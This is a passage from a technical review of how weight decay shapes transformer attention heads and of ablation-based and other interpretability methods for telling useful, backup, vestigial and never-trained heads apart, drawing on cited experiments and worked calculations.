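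The calculation also predicts that a completely faded head spreads its attention evenly and writes almost nothing. As its QK circuit shrinks, all its attention scores approach zero, so the softmax gives every token about the same weight. As its OV circuit shrinks, so does its output. Such a head should not be a sink head, because a sink head needs a much higher score for the first token than for the others.

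### Small gradients under Adam

Few heads receive exactly zero gradient, and the usual optimiser for language models makes small gradients count for more than one might expect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give the update rule for this optimiser, AdamW. For a weight θ, it amounts to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m / (√v + ε) − ηλθₜ

Here m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant. The last term is the weight decay. Dividing by √v largely cancels the gradient's size. With a constant gradient, the weight would move by about η per step whether the gradient was 0.1 or 0.00001.

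A weight holds steady when the average of m/√v balances λθ. For a weight of 0.02 and a decay rate of 0.1, that average only needs to be 0.002. A noisy gradient can therefore maintain the weight if its consistent part is about 0.2 per cent of its typical size. Adam makes the consistency of a gradient matter more than its size, so a head with a very small but steady benefit could survive.

Adam also amplifies noise. Suppose a useless head's gradients have no consistent direction and are independent from one step to the next. With a constant learning rate, its weights would settle into random values instead of shrinking to zero. Their typical size would be √(η/2λ), or about 0.039 for η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. What the head had learned would still fade at the rate calculated above, because random updates do not restore it. Large weights are therefore poor evidence that training is maintaining a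 head. A specific pattern that lasts much longer than the fading time would be better evidence.

### Why weakly useful directions vanish

Weight decay can also remove parts of a head that are slightly useful. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) show why this happens when two matrices are multiplied together, as in both circuits of a head. They analyse an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as weight decay. The two differ with AdamW, but the researchers show that, under some simplifying assumptions, both lead to the same resting points if the penalty strength is adjusted.

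The simplest case has two single weights, a and b, whose product should match a useful strength s, where s is above zero. Training minimises

½(ab − s)² + λ(a² + b²)

For any positive product p = ab, the penalty is smallest when a and b are equal, and a² + b² is then 2p. The problem becomes minimising ½(p − s)² + 2λp, which gives

ab = max(s − 2λ, 0)

A connection with s below 2λ therefore disappears completely. A single weight w shrinks but never reaches zero, because minimising ½(w − s)² + λw² gives w = s/(1 + 2λ). The table compares the two cases for λ = 0.1. This λ is scaled to a loss invented for this example, so the threshold does not carry over to a language model trained with a decay rate of 0.1.

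| Useful strength s | Product of two weights | Single weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 |

The product vanishes because the loss gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are small when both weights are small. Near zero, the loss pushes a up with a strength of about sb, while the penalty pushes it down with a strength of 2λa. If a and b are equal, the penalty is stronger whenever s is less than 2λ.

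Something similar happens with whole matrices. Any matrix can be split into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The matrix's rank is the number of directions with non-zero strength, and its nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that an L2 penalty on two multiplied matrices has the same local minima as a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product, provided the product's rank stays within what the two matrices allow. Their version halves the penalty, so in their matching example a direction vanishes when its strength is below λ instead of 2λ. They also prove that, in an idealised form of gradient descent, the difference between the two penalties shrinks exponentially during training. The pressure towards fewer directions can therefore begin long before training finishes.

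Weight decay can simplify a head without removing it. It eliminates a head's OV circuit only if every direction in the circuit is too weak to withstand the decay. If a few strong directions remain, the head still works but does fewer things.

### How much rank real models lose

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the theory on language models with 125 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. They varied the decay on the attention weights separately from that on the MLPs. They measured rank as the share of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95 per cent of the total. Stronger decay on attention lowered the rank of both circuits, and a rate of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with none.

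The lost directions do not seem to have contributed much to performance. With the MLP decay at 0.25, perplexity was 11.63 without decay on attention, 11.52 with an attention decay of 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25. With the MLP decay at 0.1, the same three settings gave 11.72, 11.67 and 11.70, differences not much larger than the variation between runs. Decay on the MLPs had a larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.25, with attention decay fixed at 0.1, lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

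The effect on rank looks weaker in newer and larger models. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models that Han and colleagues trained, the usual decay rate of 0.1 left the QK and OV circuits near full rank. Both circuits were also near full rank in the fully trained public version of the model. A decay rate of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK circuits but hardly changed that of the OV circuits. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the OV circuits stayed stable up to a decay rate of 1.0. At higher rates it collapsed, and performance also fell sharply.

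At ordinary decay rates, then, weight decay does push heads toward low rank, as the low-rank theory predicts, but the effect may be small. Full rank here means the highest rank a head's size allows. These figures are averages over heads, so a few heads could have lost most of their directions without changing the average much. But the measurements show no sign that a decay rate of 0.1 removes large numbers of heads.

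Kobayashi and colleagues also examined Llama 2 7B and found that corresponding parts of its query and key matrices had nearly equal sizes, as their theory predicts for matrices trained long enough with weight decay. This is evidence that decay affected the model, but it doesn't show how many useful or useless directions decay removed.

### More decay, more sinks, up to a point

Of the head types in these studies, researchers have counted only sink heads at several decay rates in language models. Gu and colleagues trained the same small model at eight rates. The last column below gives the fading calculation for their training schedule.

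| Decay rate | Sink heads | Validation loss | Left of an unused matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 15.4% | 3.72 | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 15.2% | 3.72 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.73 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 | 14% |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 | 2% |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 | 0.03% |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 | Almost none |

Sinks form without any weight decay, so decay is not their basic cause. Decay rates up to 0.1 made little difference. The share of sink heads rose from 15.2 to 18.2 per cent, which is only two or three of the model's 80 heads. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the number of sink heads rose much more, from about 15 to 33.

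Sun and colleagues found a larger effect at the ordinary decay rate of 0.1 in a model with 7 billion parameters. Compared with no decay, that rate increased the share of heads with sinks from 33.8 to 46.0 per cent and reduced perplexity from 10.4 to 10.1.

One explanation is that decay makes marginal heads idle. A head that helps only a little can't maintain its weights against the decay, so training reduces its output by directing its attention to the first token. Sun and colleagues favour another explanation, that sinks are a sign of healthy optimisation, and that decay increases them because it helps the model train well. Their other experiments mostly fit this:

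| Change to the 7B model's training | Sink heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (decay 0.1, peak learning rate 0.0003) | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 18.6% | 11.8 |
| Twice the learning rate | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Four times the learning rate | 39.2% | 10.2 |
| Learning rate never lowered | 56.8% | 10.7 |
| Twice as much training text | 63.3% | 9.5 |

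The exception is the model whose learning rate never fell, which had more sinks than the baseline and worse perplexity. The results from Gu and colleagues are a bigger problem for this explanation. Good optimisation can't explain why raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubled the number of sinks while the loss got worse by 0.07 nats.

Some of the learning-rate results may be due to weight decay. AdamW multiplies the decay rate by the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate also doubles how fast unused weights shrink, and longer training gives them more time to shrink. That would explain why the model whose learning rate never fell had so many sinks. But decay can't explain all of these results, because Gu and colleagues found fewer sinks at lower learning rates even when they trained for more steps to compensate.

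The idle-head explanation fits the increase from 0.1 to 0.5 better, but it doesn't explain why the extra heads are sinks. A head whose weights only decayed should spread its attention evenly, so it would not count as a sink. Something must therefore be maintaining the QK circuits of the extra sink heads against the decay, most likely the gradient. If decay weakened a sink, the head would attend more to other tokens and add noise to the residual stream. That would raise the loss, and the resulting gradient would strengthen the sink again.

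The low-rank result suggests why decay might favour sinks over other attention patterns. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of sink tokens usually lie in only one or two dimensions, so a head may need only one or two strong directions in its QK circuit to attend to them. Matching many different words requires more directions. Moderate decay could remove the weaker directions and leave the one that produces the sink, while very strong decay would remove that one too. This would fit the rise in sinks up to a decay rate of 0.5 and their disappearance by 5.0. It is a conjecture, because neither study measured the rank of individual sink heads. The models with the strongest decay also trained badly, which alone may explain why their sinks disappeared.

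Han and colleagues did not count sinks in the models they trained, but doing so could help to separate the two explanations. In most of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a decay rate of 0.5 or 0.6 gave the lowest validation loss of the rates tested. In an OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 was best, and raising the rate to 1.0 increased the loss from 2.61 to 2.71. If sinks track good optimisation, their number should peak at different decay rates in these two cases, whereas the peaks should be closer together if decay itself produces sinks.

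### Are heads more alike from one run to the next?

A head that appears in every training run of a model is less likely to be an accident than one that appears in a single run. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style model with up to 124 million parameters. They trained the smaller models 50 times each and the largest five times, starting each run from different random weights.

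A head's stability score is the similarity between its attention pattern and that of the closest matching head in the same layer of another run, averaged over all the other runs. A score of 1 means that every run contained a head with the same pattern. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth.

Bali and colleagues noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so they trained matching sets of models with Adam and with AdamW, which adds weight decay as a separate step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the models with eight or twelve layers and in all the models without MLPs, but made little difference in shallow models with MLPs. Perplexity was nearly the same with either optimiser. Weight decay can therefore change which attention patterns a model develops without much effect on how well it predicts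 text.

AdamW's higher stability score does not necessarily mean that it produces the same specialised heads each time. Two sink heads have almost identical attention patterns whatever else they do, so a model with more sinks would get a higher score. Bali and colleagues found that the most stable layers were those whose heads most resembled one another, as one would expect if generic patterns account for much of the stability. Repeating the comparison without sink heads would show how much of the improvement remains. The score also ignores OV circuits, so two heads could match perfectly but write different information to the residual stream.

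An unstable head, one that is peculiar to a single training run, can still be useful in that run. When Bali and colleagues ablated heads one at a time, the less stable heads in later layers tended to affect perplexity more than the stable ones beside them, although the correlations were small and noisy.

### Similar heads in grokking

Researchers have tested a wider range of decay rates in models that learn modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 97. These models often memorise their training examples first and start solving new ones much later. This late improvement is called grokking, and weight decay strongly affects when it happens.

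Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, measured how similar the attention patterns of heads in the same layer were during training, on a scale where 1 means identical. In a four-layer model with eight heads per layer and a weight decay of 1.0, similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to about 0.88 while accuracy stayed high.

At decay rates below about 0.016, the models almost never grokked within the training time. Between 0.1 and 2.0, nearly all of them did, and stronger decay made them grok sooner. At a rate of 10, all the heads in a layer had exactly the same attention pattern and the model failed. With Verma's learning rate of 0.001, an unused weight at that decay rate loses half its size every 69 steps. We would expect identical patterns if every QK circuit had shrunk to almost nothing and left every head spreading its attention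 evenly, though Verma does not identify that as the cause.

Verma also gave two of the eight heads new random weights at the point when the heads differed most. All 20 of these models still grokked, and their final accuracy was no lower than that of models left alone. Resetting these heads reduced how different the heads became, while shrinking the model's weights at the same point had no clear effect. So these models did not depend on keeping particular heads, although they could retrain the replacements afterwards.

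These models are small, and their three-token inputs leave attention patterns little room to differ. Heads with similar attention patterns also aren't necessarily redundant, because their OV circuits may differ. The results are evidence that weight decay can change how heads divide up a task, but weaker evidence of how it affects heads in language models.

### Decay can also increase redundancy

Weight decay can increase redundancy, although one might expect it to remove duplicate mechanisms because each copy adds to the total size of the weights. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports this increase in two-layer models that learned addition modulo 53. Schiffman looked for the smallest set of directions in a model's internal vectors that was both necessary and sufficient for the task. This set grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 when decay was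 left on after grokking, but stayed compact when decay was switched off.

The extra dimensions were redundant. The model needed about as many dimensions as before to do the task, but Schiffman had to remove far more of them to reduce it to guessing. The model can do this kind of addition with any of 26 equivalent rotations, and under continued decay it came close to using all of them.

Schiffman explains this with the arithmetic of squared weights. Suppose the task needs a total contribution of 1, and the penalty on each mechanism is the square of its contribution. One mechanism alone has a penalty of 1. Two that contribute 0.5 each have a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and ten that contribute 0.1 each have a total penalty of 0.1. The total penalty is lowest when the model uses every available copy weakly.

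The same arithmetic gives a different result for attention heads. A head's contribution passes through the product of two matrices, and in the scalar case the smallest penalty for a product p was 2λp. Two heads that contribute 0.5 each therefore incur the same penalty as one that contributes 1. The second head also needs its own QK circuit, which adds to the penalty. On this simple calculation, decay should favour one induction head over two that do the same job. The calculation leaves out Adam, the other layers and any benefit from having several heads while the task is still hard. Schiffman measured dimensions of the internal vectors, not heads, so the experiment does not show which effect is stronger for heads.

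### Which mechanism the decay falls on

Weight decay can also determine whether a model keeps using its attention heads for a task or memorises the answers instead. Singh and colleagues added an L2 penalty in experiments where transformers learned to label characters from examples in the prompt and later stopped doing so. Up to a point, a stronger penalty made in-context learning fade less. At some settings, in-context learning seemed not to fade at all, and the memorised answers seemed to fade instead. They had expected something like this from grokking, where regularisation appears to favour general solutions over memorised ones. They ran each experiment with only two random seeds and describe the result cautiously.

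Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found the opposite in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. Their model had one attention layer followed by an MLP. Its input was 100 labelled items followed by a repeat of one of them, which it had to label. The attention layer could find the matching item and copy its label, or the MLP could memorise every label. When they regularised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP, in-context learning appeared and then faded to chance.

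They explain this with a simplified model in which attention and the MLP each add to the logit of the right label. The gradient that maintains the attention head is proportional to the probability that the whole model gives the wrong label. In an invented example, attention puts the right label ahead by 3 logits and the MLP adds nothing, so the wrong label has a probability of 4.7 per cent. If the MLP later memorises the answer and adds 5 logits, that probability falls to 0.03 per cent, and the gradient on the head becomes about 140 times smaller. Because the penalty on the head's weights stays the same, the head shrinks.

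Nguyen and Reddy's experiment shows how training could remove a vestigial head. The head was useful until another component took over, and regularisation then erased the head's remaining ability. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, regularisation had the reverse effect and weakened memorisation. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that the outcome depends on how heavily regularisation falls on each competing mechanism, as well as on its overall strength.

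Kobayashi and colleagues varied weight decay separately for attention and MLPs in language models, which is the kind of experiment needed to test this at a larger scale. They reported rank and perplexity, but not how much the models relied on in-context learning or which heads formed.

### Heads that these experiments did not count

None of these studies counted backup, negative, previous-token or duplicate-token heads at different decay rates, and none counted induction heads in language models that differed only in their decay. Bali and colleagues compared all attention patterns together, so their results can't show whether AdamW makes any of these types more or less common.

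By the fading calculation, a backup head that never helped the intact model would keep only about 0.25 per cent of each circuit after 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay rate of 0.1. If researchers found strong backup heads in a model trained that way, something other than rare emergencies must have maintained them, most likely other useful work the heads were doing. At a decay rate of 0.01, more than half of each circuit would survive, so the same finding would be much weaker evidence of this.

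The effect of weight decay on negative heads is harder to predict. Decay might make them less common, because smaller weights could make a model's early predictions less overconfident and leave less for later heads to correct. But it might also create them. Urdshals and Urdshals suggested that the suppressing head in their sorting model resulted from weight decay on a spare copying head. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by training otherwise identical models at several decay rates and measuring how strongly their heads suppress copied tokens.

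## Tests that separate the readings

Training otherwise identical models at several decay rates takes a lot of compute, so most researchers test the heads of a finished model directly, usually by ablation. If ablating a head clearly raises the loss on ordinary text, that is good evidence that the head is useful. If the loss hardly changes, the head could still be a redundant copy, a backup, a vestige or never-trained capacity, and distinguishing between these requires other tests.

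### How ablation goes wrong

Ablation can put a model into a state it never reaches in normal use. Suppose a head writes +1 along some direction when the text is a question and −1 when it is a statement. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, about 0. The head never produces that value in normal use, and later components may respond badly to it.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split a small language model's weights into many small pieces. Given "< u , v", the model assigned the closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing all but one of the relevant output pieces in the last attention layer lowered the probability only to 0.498, while removing the remaining piece essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this piece mainly keeps the model's internal values at their usual size, though ablation alone would make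 it look like the most important part of the layer.

Li and Janson found that the measured damage also depends on the replacement value. A head whose removal raises the loss under one replacement but not under others therefore needs closer examination before anyone calls it useful.

Compensation causes the opposite error, because later components can make up for the loss of a useful head. Holding those components at their original outputs prevents this, but it also excludes any effect the head has through them. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more basic doubt from Rushing and Nanda. After an ablation, the model is outside the conditions it was trained for, so "self-repair" may be the wrong description of what happens.

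### Removing a head together with its substitutes

Joint ablation measures how much a head helps when its possible substitutes are missing, so it can distinguish a redundant copy or a backup from a vestige or a never-trained head. It can't distinguish a redundant copy from a backup, because in both cases removing the heads together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Those two differ in how much they add to the correct token's logit when the other head is removed. A redundant copy adds the same amount as before, while a backup adds more.

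One can check for this using log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a token with probability p. If two components each add a fixed amount to the right token's logit and affect no other token, their effects on the log-odds add up exactly, even where the loss is nearly flat. Braun and colleagues separately and jointly removed two pieces of MLP weights that support the ">" prediction. The last three columns below are calculated from their probabilities.

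| Removed | Probability of ">" | Log-odds | Change in log-odds | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | 0.19 | – | – |
| One piece | 0.158 | −1.67 | −1.86 | 1.24 |
| The other piece | 0.243 | −1.14 | −1.32 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 | −3.22 | 2.48 |

The separate changes in log-odds from the two MLP pieces add up to about 3.2, the same as the joint change, so neither piece seems to take over from the other. The loss shows an interaction of about 0.4 nats, which looks like redundancy or compensation, but it arises because the loss rises more steeply once the right token has become unlikely. This result comes from one prompt, but the same calculation works for heads.

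The main weakness of joint ablation is that researchers have to choose which substitute heads to remove along with the main one. Backup heads are easier to find than redundant copies because their outputs change when the main head is removed. The outputs of redundant copies don't, so researchers have to look for heads with similar attention patterns and OV circuits. If they miss one, a useful head can look vestigial. Removing several heads also disturbs the model more than removing one, so the results should be compared with those from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

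### Why narrow tasks mislead

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for examining what a head does across ordinary text. The tool shows where the head attends, searches for clusters in its queries, keys and outputs, and breaks its attention scores down into contributions from recognisable features of the text.

Earlier work had linked an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 to line width. At a newline, the head attends to the previous newline and helps compute the length of the current line. On ordinary text, it also has two unrelated behaviours. When the model reads "1776" as the tokens "1" and "776", the head attends from the second to the first. It does the same with long words that the model reads in parts, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into three separate clusters, one for each behaviour.

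If another head took over the line-width task, a test on line widths would make this head look redundant or vestigial, even though it still joined split words. This head's behaviour was also hard to describe completely. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from the examples.

A narrow task can also make a general function look specialised. Earlier work found that one head in the same model selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to find and copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant. The researchers' best guess is that this is its one general function, but they aren't fully convinced because they lack a description precise enough to test on every example.

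Attention patterns can also mislead. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a third head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The head was responding to information about Zambia that an earlier head had written into the residual stream at "a", though its attention to such an uninformative token made it look inactive. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

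Researchers sorted about 5 million attention patterns from head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) of a four-layer model without MLPs, using 5,000 samples of the model's training text. The head most often attended to the last few tokens. Its next most common state was inactive, with its attention on the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Many other patterns fitted no simple category.

The researchers then made the head attend only to the start marker at the position where it is normally active. The share of correct top predictions fell from 93 to 25 per cent on an induction task, from 100 to 4 per cent on a task about indentation in code, and from 100 to 80 per cent on a task where the head attended to the previous token. Redirecting the head is probably less disruptive than zeroing it, because the head often attends to that marker anyway.

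One could call head 1.4 an induction head, a previous-token head or an inactive head, depending on the text. The researchers wrote the prompts to trigger each behaviour, so the results do not show how much the head lowers the average loss. HeadVis is good at revealing behaviours that a narrow test would miss, but it also cannot show whether they help, which requires an intervention.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

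Anthropic researchers measured the effect of single connections on the output ("effectiveness") separately from their benefit ("helpfulness") in the tiny one-layer model described in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

The researchers estimate effectiveness as

½ E[Varₚ(a)]

where a is the list of amounts that the connection adds to the logits, Varₚ is the variance of those amounts weighted by the output probabilities, and E is the average over text. Suppose a connection adds 1 to the logit of a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the effectiveness is 0.125 nats. If its probability is 0.0001, the effectiveness is only 0.00005 nats. A large weight can therefore hardly matter if it always supports a token that the rest of the model has ruled out.

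Helpfulness is harder to measure because a single connection usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The researchers needed 1 billion tokens to estimate it for a random sample of connections.

They then removed connections in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 45 per cent raised the loss by 0.0001 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Removing the least effective 70 per cent, about 232 million connections, raised it by only 0.01 nats. These connections can't have been substituting for one another much, or removing them all together would have raised the loss more. Some could still be substitutes for connections that remained.

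In a sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that 2.43 per cent of connections supply 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent supply 99 per cent. Much of the rest is noise that doesn't stop the model from working. The researchers trained the model without weight decay, so a model trained with it may have a different amount of noise.

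The same two measurements, effect size and benefit, would be informative for a whole head. A large effect suggests a working mechanism if the head clearly helps, and a harmful by-product or a malfunctioning backup if the head raises the loss. A small effect is much less conclusive. A head also contains many connections, so it can be beneficial on average even if some of them are harmful.

### Parts that one can remove in any combination

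Braun and colleagues split each weight matrix of a language model into simple pieces instead of assuming that the head is the right unit. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. They trained the model themselves, with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were ever in use, and about 205 were needed at a typical token. Because they remove weights and not activations, they do not have to choose a replacement value.

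A second network predicts which pieces the model needs at each token. Fully or partly removing any combination of the other pieces must then leave the output nearly unchanged. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers try random ones and also search for the one that changes the output most.

Removing the supposedly unneeded pieces in different combinations is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose piece A adds 2.0 to a logit and piece B subtracts 2.0. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would count both as unneeded. Removing only one shifts the logit by 2.0, so the stricter test would count both as needed. Much of self-repair involves opposing contributions of this kind, which the weaker test could miss.

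Suppose a name mover head and its backup can each supply the right name alone. Removing them one at a time suggests that the model needs neither. A stricter test also includes removing both at once, which shows that the model needs at least one of them.

However, the rule may not determine which one. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that if two pathways are each sufficient, an explanation containing only one of them will pass the usual tests. Partial removal can sometimes distinguish between them. If the backup switches on only when the name mover is completely removed, it won't compensate when the name mover is weakened by half, so an explanation that keeps only the backup fails.

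The stricter rule makes a large difference on the prompt "The princess lost her crown". The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues found six pieces that raised this to 0.895 when everything else was removed, which makes the other pieces look useless or harmful. But when they left in the worst combination of other pieces they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six lacked the pieces that normally suppress other predictions. A set of 150 pieces, chosen to withstand such a search, still gave 0.443.

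The rule can also be too strict, because a long enough search can combine small amounts of noise from many unused pieces until the output changes. The average divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Braun and colleagues do not know how much robustness to require. If the search is too weak, useful backups may count as unneeded, and if it is too strong, the model may appear to need pieces that are only noise.

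Their results also make it harder to judge any single head on its own. Most of the query and key pieces have weights in all six heads of a layer. That alone is weak evidence that the heads share work, but the researchers also traced particular behaviours, including attention to the previous token, across several heads. If a mechanism is spread over six heads, each head may look dispensable even though the mechanism is essential.

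### Nudging a head's weights

Ablation removes a head completely. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, instead make small random changes to a head's weights while holding the rest of the model fixed. The sampling favours changes that keep the loss low. They estimate the coefficient as

λ = nβ × (average loss after the changes − original loss)

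where n is the sample size and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. A low coefficient means that many different weights would do about equally well. A high one means that the head's performance depends on a lot of detail in its weights.

In a two-layer model without MLPs and with eight heads in each layer, heads of the same type had similar coefficients throughout training. In the second layer, the heads that had memorised many common token sequences had high coefficients, while heads that followed simpler rules, such as induction and bracket matching, had lower ones. A low coefficient therefore doesn't mean that a head is useless.

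The method is more informative when applied to different kinds of text. The model's two induction heads had partly divided the work between them, but their coefficients were almost the same on ordinary training text. On computer code, one head had a much higher coefficient. Ablation supported this difference, since removing that head did more harm to the model's predictions of repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

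The coefficients also helped identify heads that changed roles. At step 8,500, one first-layer head supported a set of common sequences. By step 50,000, ablating it mainly hurt bracket matching. The researchers think it had largely stopped predicting sequences by itself and started passing information to heads in the second layer. Someone who studied only its early role might have called it a vestige.

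The estimates assume that the loss is at a local minimum, which is unlikely during training, and nobody knows the true coefficients of these models. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values. The method also changes one head at a time in an otherwise intact model, so it gives little evidence about what a backup head would do if the main head were missing.

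### Which tokens a head supports or suppresses

Baker and colleagues extended this approach to individual tokens. Their measure, called a susceptibility, compares how small changes to a head's weights affect the overall loss with how they affect the loss on one token. If the changes that raise the overall loss also tend to make "sat" less likely after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the susceptibility is negative and the trained head was probably supporting "sat", which the researchers call expression. If the same changes tend to make "sat" more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head was probably suppressing it.

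In a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, the heads mostly responded alike. One pattern, related to where words begin and end, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the heads involved in induction from all the others. The heads tended to support repeated sequences if they were in the induction group and suppress them if they were not. The same separation appeared in all four models trained from different starting weights, which suggests it is not an accident of one run.

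Susceptibilities could help show what an apparently idle or harmful head does on ordinary text without replacing its output, but they do not measure its benefit. Their correlation with the changes in loss after ablation was very small. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities add new information, but it also means they cannot replace ablation. "Suppression" here includes indirect as well as direct effects, so it means something different than it does for copy-suppression heads. The values also depend on a sampling method whose settings have poorly understood effects.

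### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a version of BERT that had random weights. Using its internal values for 300 film-review sentences, a simple classifier could predict with some success whether a review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. They recommend running the same analysis on many random networks and calculating

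p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained one. If none of 99 random networks does, p is 0.01. Someone who picks out the strongest induction head among a model's 384 heads should compare it with the strongest of the 384 heads in each random network, because the best of many random scores can look impressive.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into patterns that people can try to describe. In many settings, the patterns from random versions of Pythia scored about as well for interpretability as those from the trained models. The scores did not capture that the random networks' patterns were simpler, with most responding to only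 one or a few different tokens. The study did not examine heads, but a head's tidy attention pattern could likewise come from the text or the architecture, without any training.

The most useful control for heads may be their initial weights, which are public for Pythia. A never-trained head should still resemble its initial weights, apart from shrinkage due to weight decay and noise in the updates, whereas a vestigial head should not. This comparison can show that training shaped a head, but not that the head is useful. Méloux and colleagues call removing the false findings that such a control catches "a very low bar".

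### What each reading predicts

The table lists predictions for ablation, checkpoints and retraining. "Substitutes" are other components that might do the head's work. Retraining without a head means training again from the same initial weights with that head's output held at zero throughout. The fair comparison is a run without a different head from the same layer, because removing any head makes the model slightly smaller. For language models, the retraining entries are predictions, not results.

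| Reading | Loss when only this head is removed | Loss when this head is removed after its substitutes | Earlier checkpoints | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working mechanism | Rises | Rises | The benefit appears and remains | Without the head, another head does the work or the final loss is higher. The head survives ordinary decay |
| Redundant copy | Hardly changes | Rises | The head may have mattered more while the task was hard | Without the head, learning may be slower but the final loss is similar. The effect of more decay is unclear |
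| Backup | Hardly changes | Rises | The head may never have contributed much, or another head displaced it | Without the head, the final loss is similar. With more decay, the head fades unless it has other work |
| Malfunctioning backup | Falls | Rises | The ability to take over appears along with the harm | Without the head, the final loss may be lower. If failures during training created it, preventing them should prevent it |
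| Vestige | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Removing the head once raised the loss | Without the head, early learning may be slower. With more decay, its old structure fades faster |
| Spandrel | Can rise, fall or stay the same | Can rise, fall or stay the same | The head appears along with the structure that causes it | The head should disappear if one prevents that structure from forming |
| Never-trained capacity | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The head never helped | Without the head, the final loss is similar. With more decay, its starting weights fade faster |

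Several pairs of readings are hard to tell apart. A vestige and a never-trained head give the same results in every ablation of the finished model, so distinguishing them requires the checkpoints or the starting weights. A redundant copy and a backup give the same losses in both ablation columns but differ in how much the head contributes while its substitutes are working. Removing either a malfunctioning backup or a harmful spandrel can lower the loss. Joint ablation can distinguish them only if the spandrel can't also take over another head's work.

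The two readings that are hardest to tell apart are a working mechanism and a spandrel that has acquired a use. They differ only in how they arose, so no test of the finished model can distinguish them. Even checkpoints saved during training may not help if the head became useful soon after it appeared.

### One head, step by step

In a hypothetical model trained for 140,000 steps, head J copies names to the output, and a later head, K, sometimes seems to do the same. Researchers measure the model's average loss on text like its training data.

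| Heads removed | Loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.000 | – |
| K | 3.001 | 0.001 |
| J | 3.020 | 0.020 |
| J and K | 3.061 | 0.061 |
| J and a random head from K's layer | 3.021 | 0.021 |

Removing K alone barely raises the loss. If J has already been removed, removing K raises the loss by 0.041 nats, about 40 times as much, while removing a random head instead raises it by only 0.001. K is therefore neither a vestige nor capacity that was never trained. The small rise from removing K alone also counts against K being a malfunctioning backup, provided the researchers used enough text to be confident that the rise is above zero.

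K could still be a redundant copy or a backup. On sentences with names, K adds 0.1 to the correct name's logit in the intact model and 0.9 when J is missing. K's contribution increases without J, so K is a backup on these sentences.

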